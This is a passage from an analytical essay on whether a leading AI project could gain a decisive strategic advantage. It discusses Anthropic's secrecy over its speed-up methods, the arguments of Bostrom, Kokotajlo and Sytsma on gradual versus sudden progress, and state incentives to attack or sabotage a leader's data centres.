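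Anthropic seems to think that others could learn those methods. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, secrecy protects the lead, but one leak or a few departing researchers could close much of it.

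### Can gradual progress still produce one dominant project?

Long before these measurements, researchers debated whether one AI project could dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Sceptics replied that such a lead would require a sudden jump in progress, because if progress were continuous, rivals would stay close behind and could imitate each advance.

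Sytsma cites a reply by Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who argued that gradual progress could still produce a decisive advantage. When everyone is moving faster, the same lead in months is a larger gap in capability. A six-month lead is 7 ECI points at 14 points a year, and 28 at 56 points a year. Gradual economic growth can also produce a large gap. In Sytsma's model, a 100-fold income gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower, with no sudden jump.

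Even a large gap in capability or income may not give the leader control over others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the rest. Sytsma does not assume that economic dominance brings military or political control. A company is further from such control than a state, because a government can regulate it, seize its data centres or cut off its power.

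Rivals may also try to stop the leader before it builds AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if states believe AGI will bring a decisive advantage, they have a reason to attack before an opponent gets it. The danger is greatest if that opponent cannot credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate them. A less extreme response would be to sabotage data centres or power supplies.

Sabotage works only if the rival notices the lead in time. A leader could try to hide its progress, but data centres are hard to hide, and a rival that knows little may assume the lead is large. Rivals who believe that a small lead will soon become permanent therefore have their strongest reason to act while it is still small. The leader has to weigh the expected gain from arriving first against the chance that rivals will stop it.
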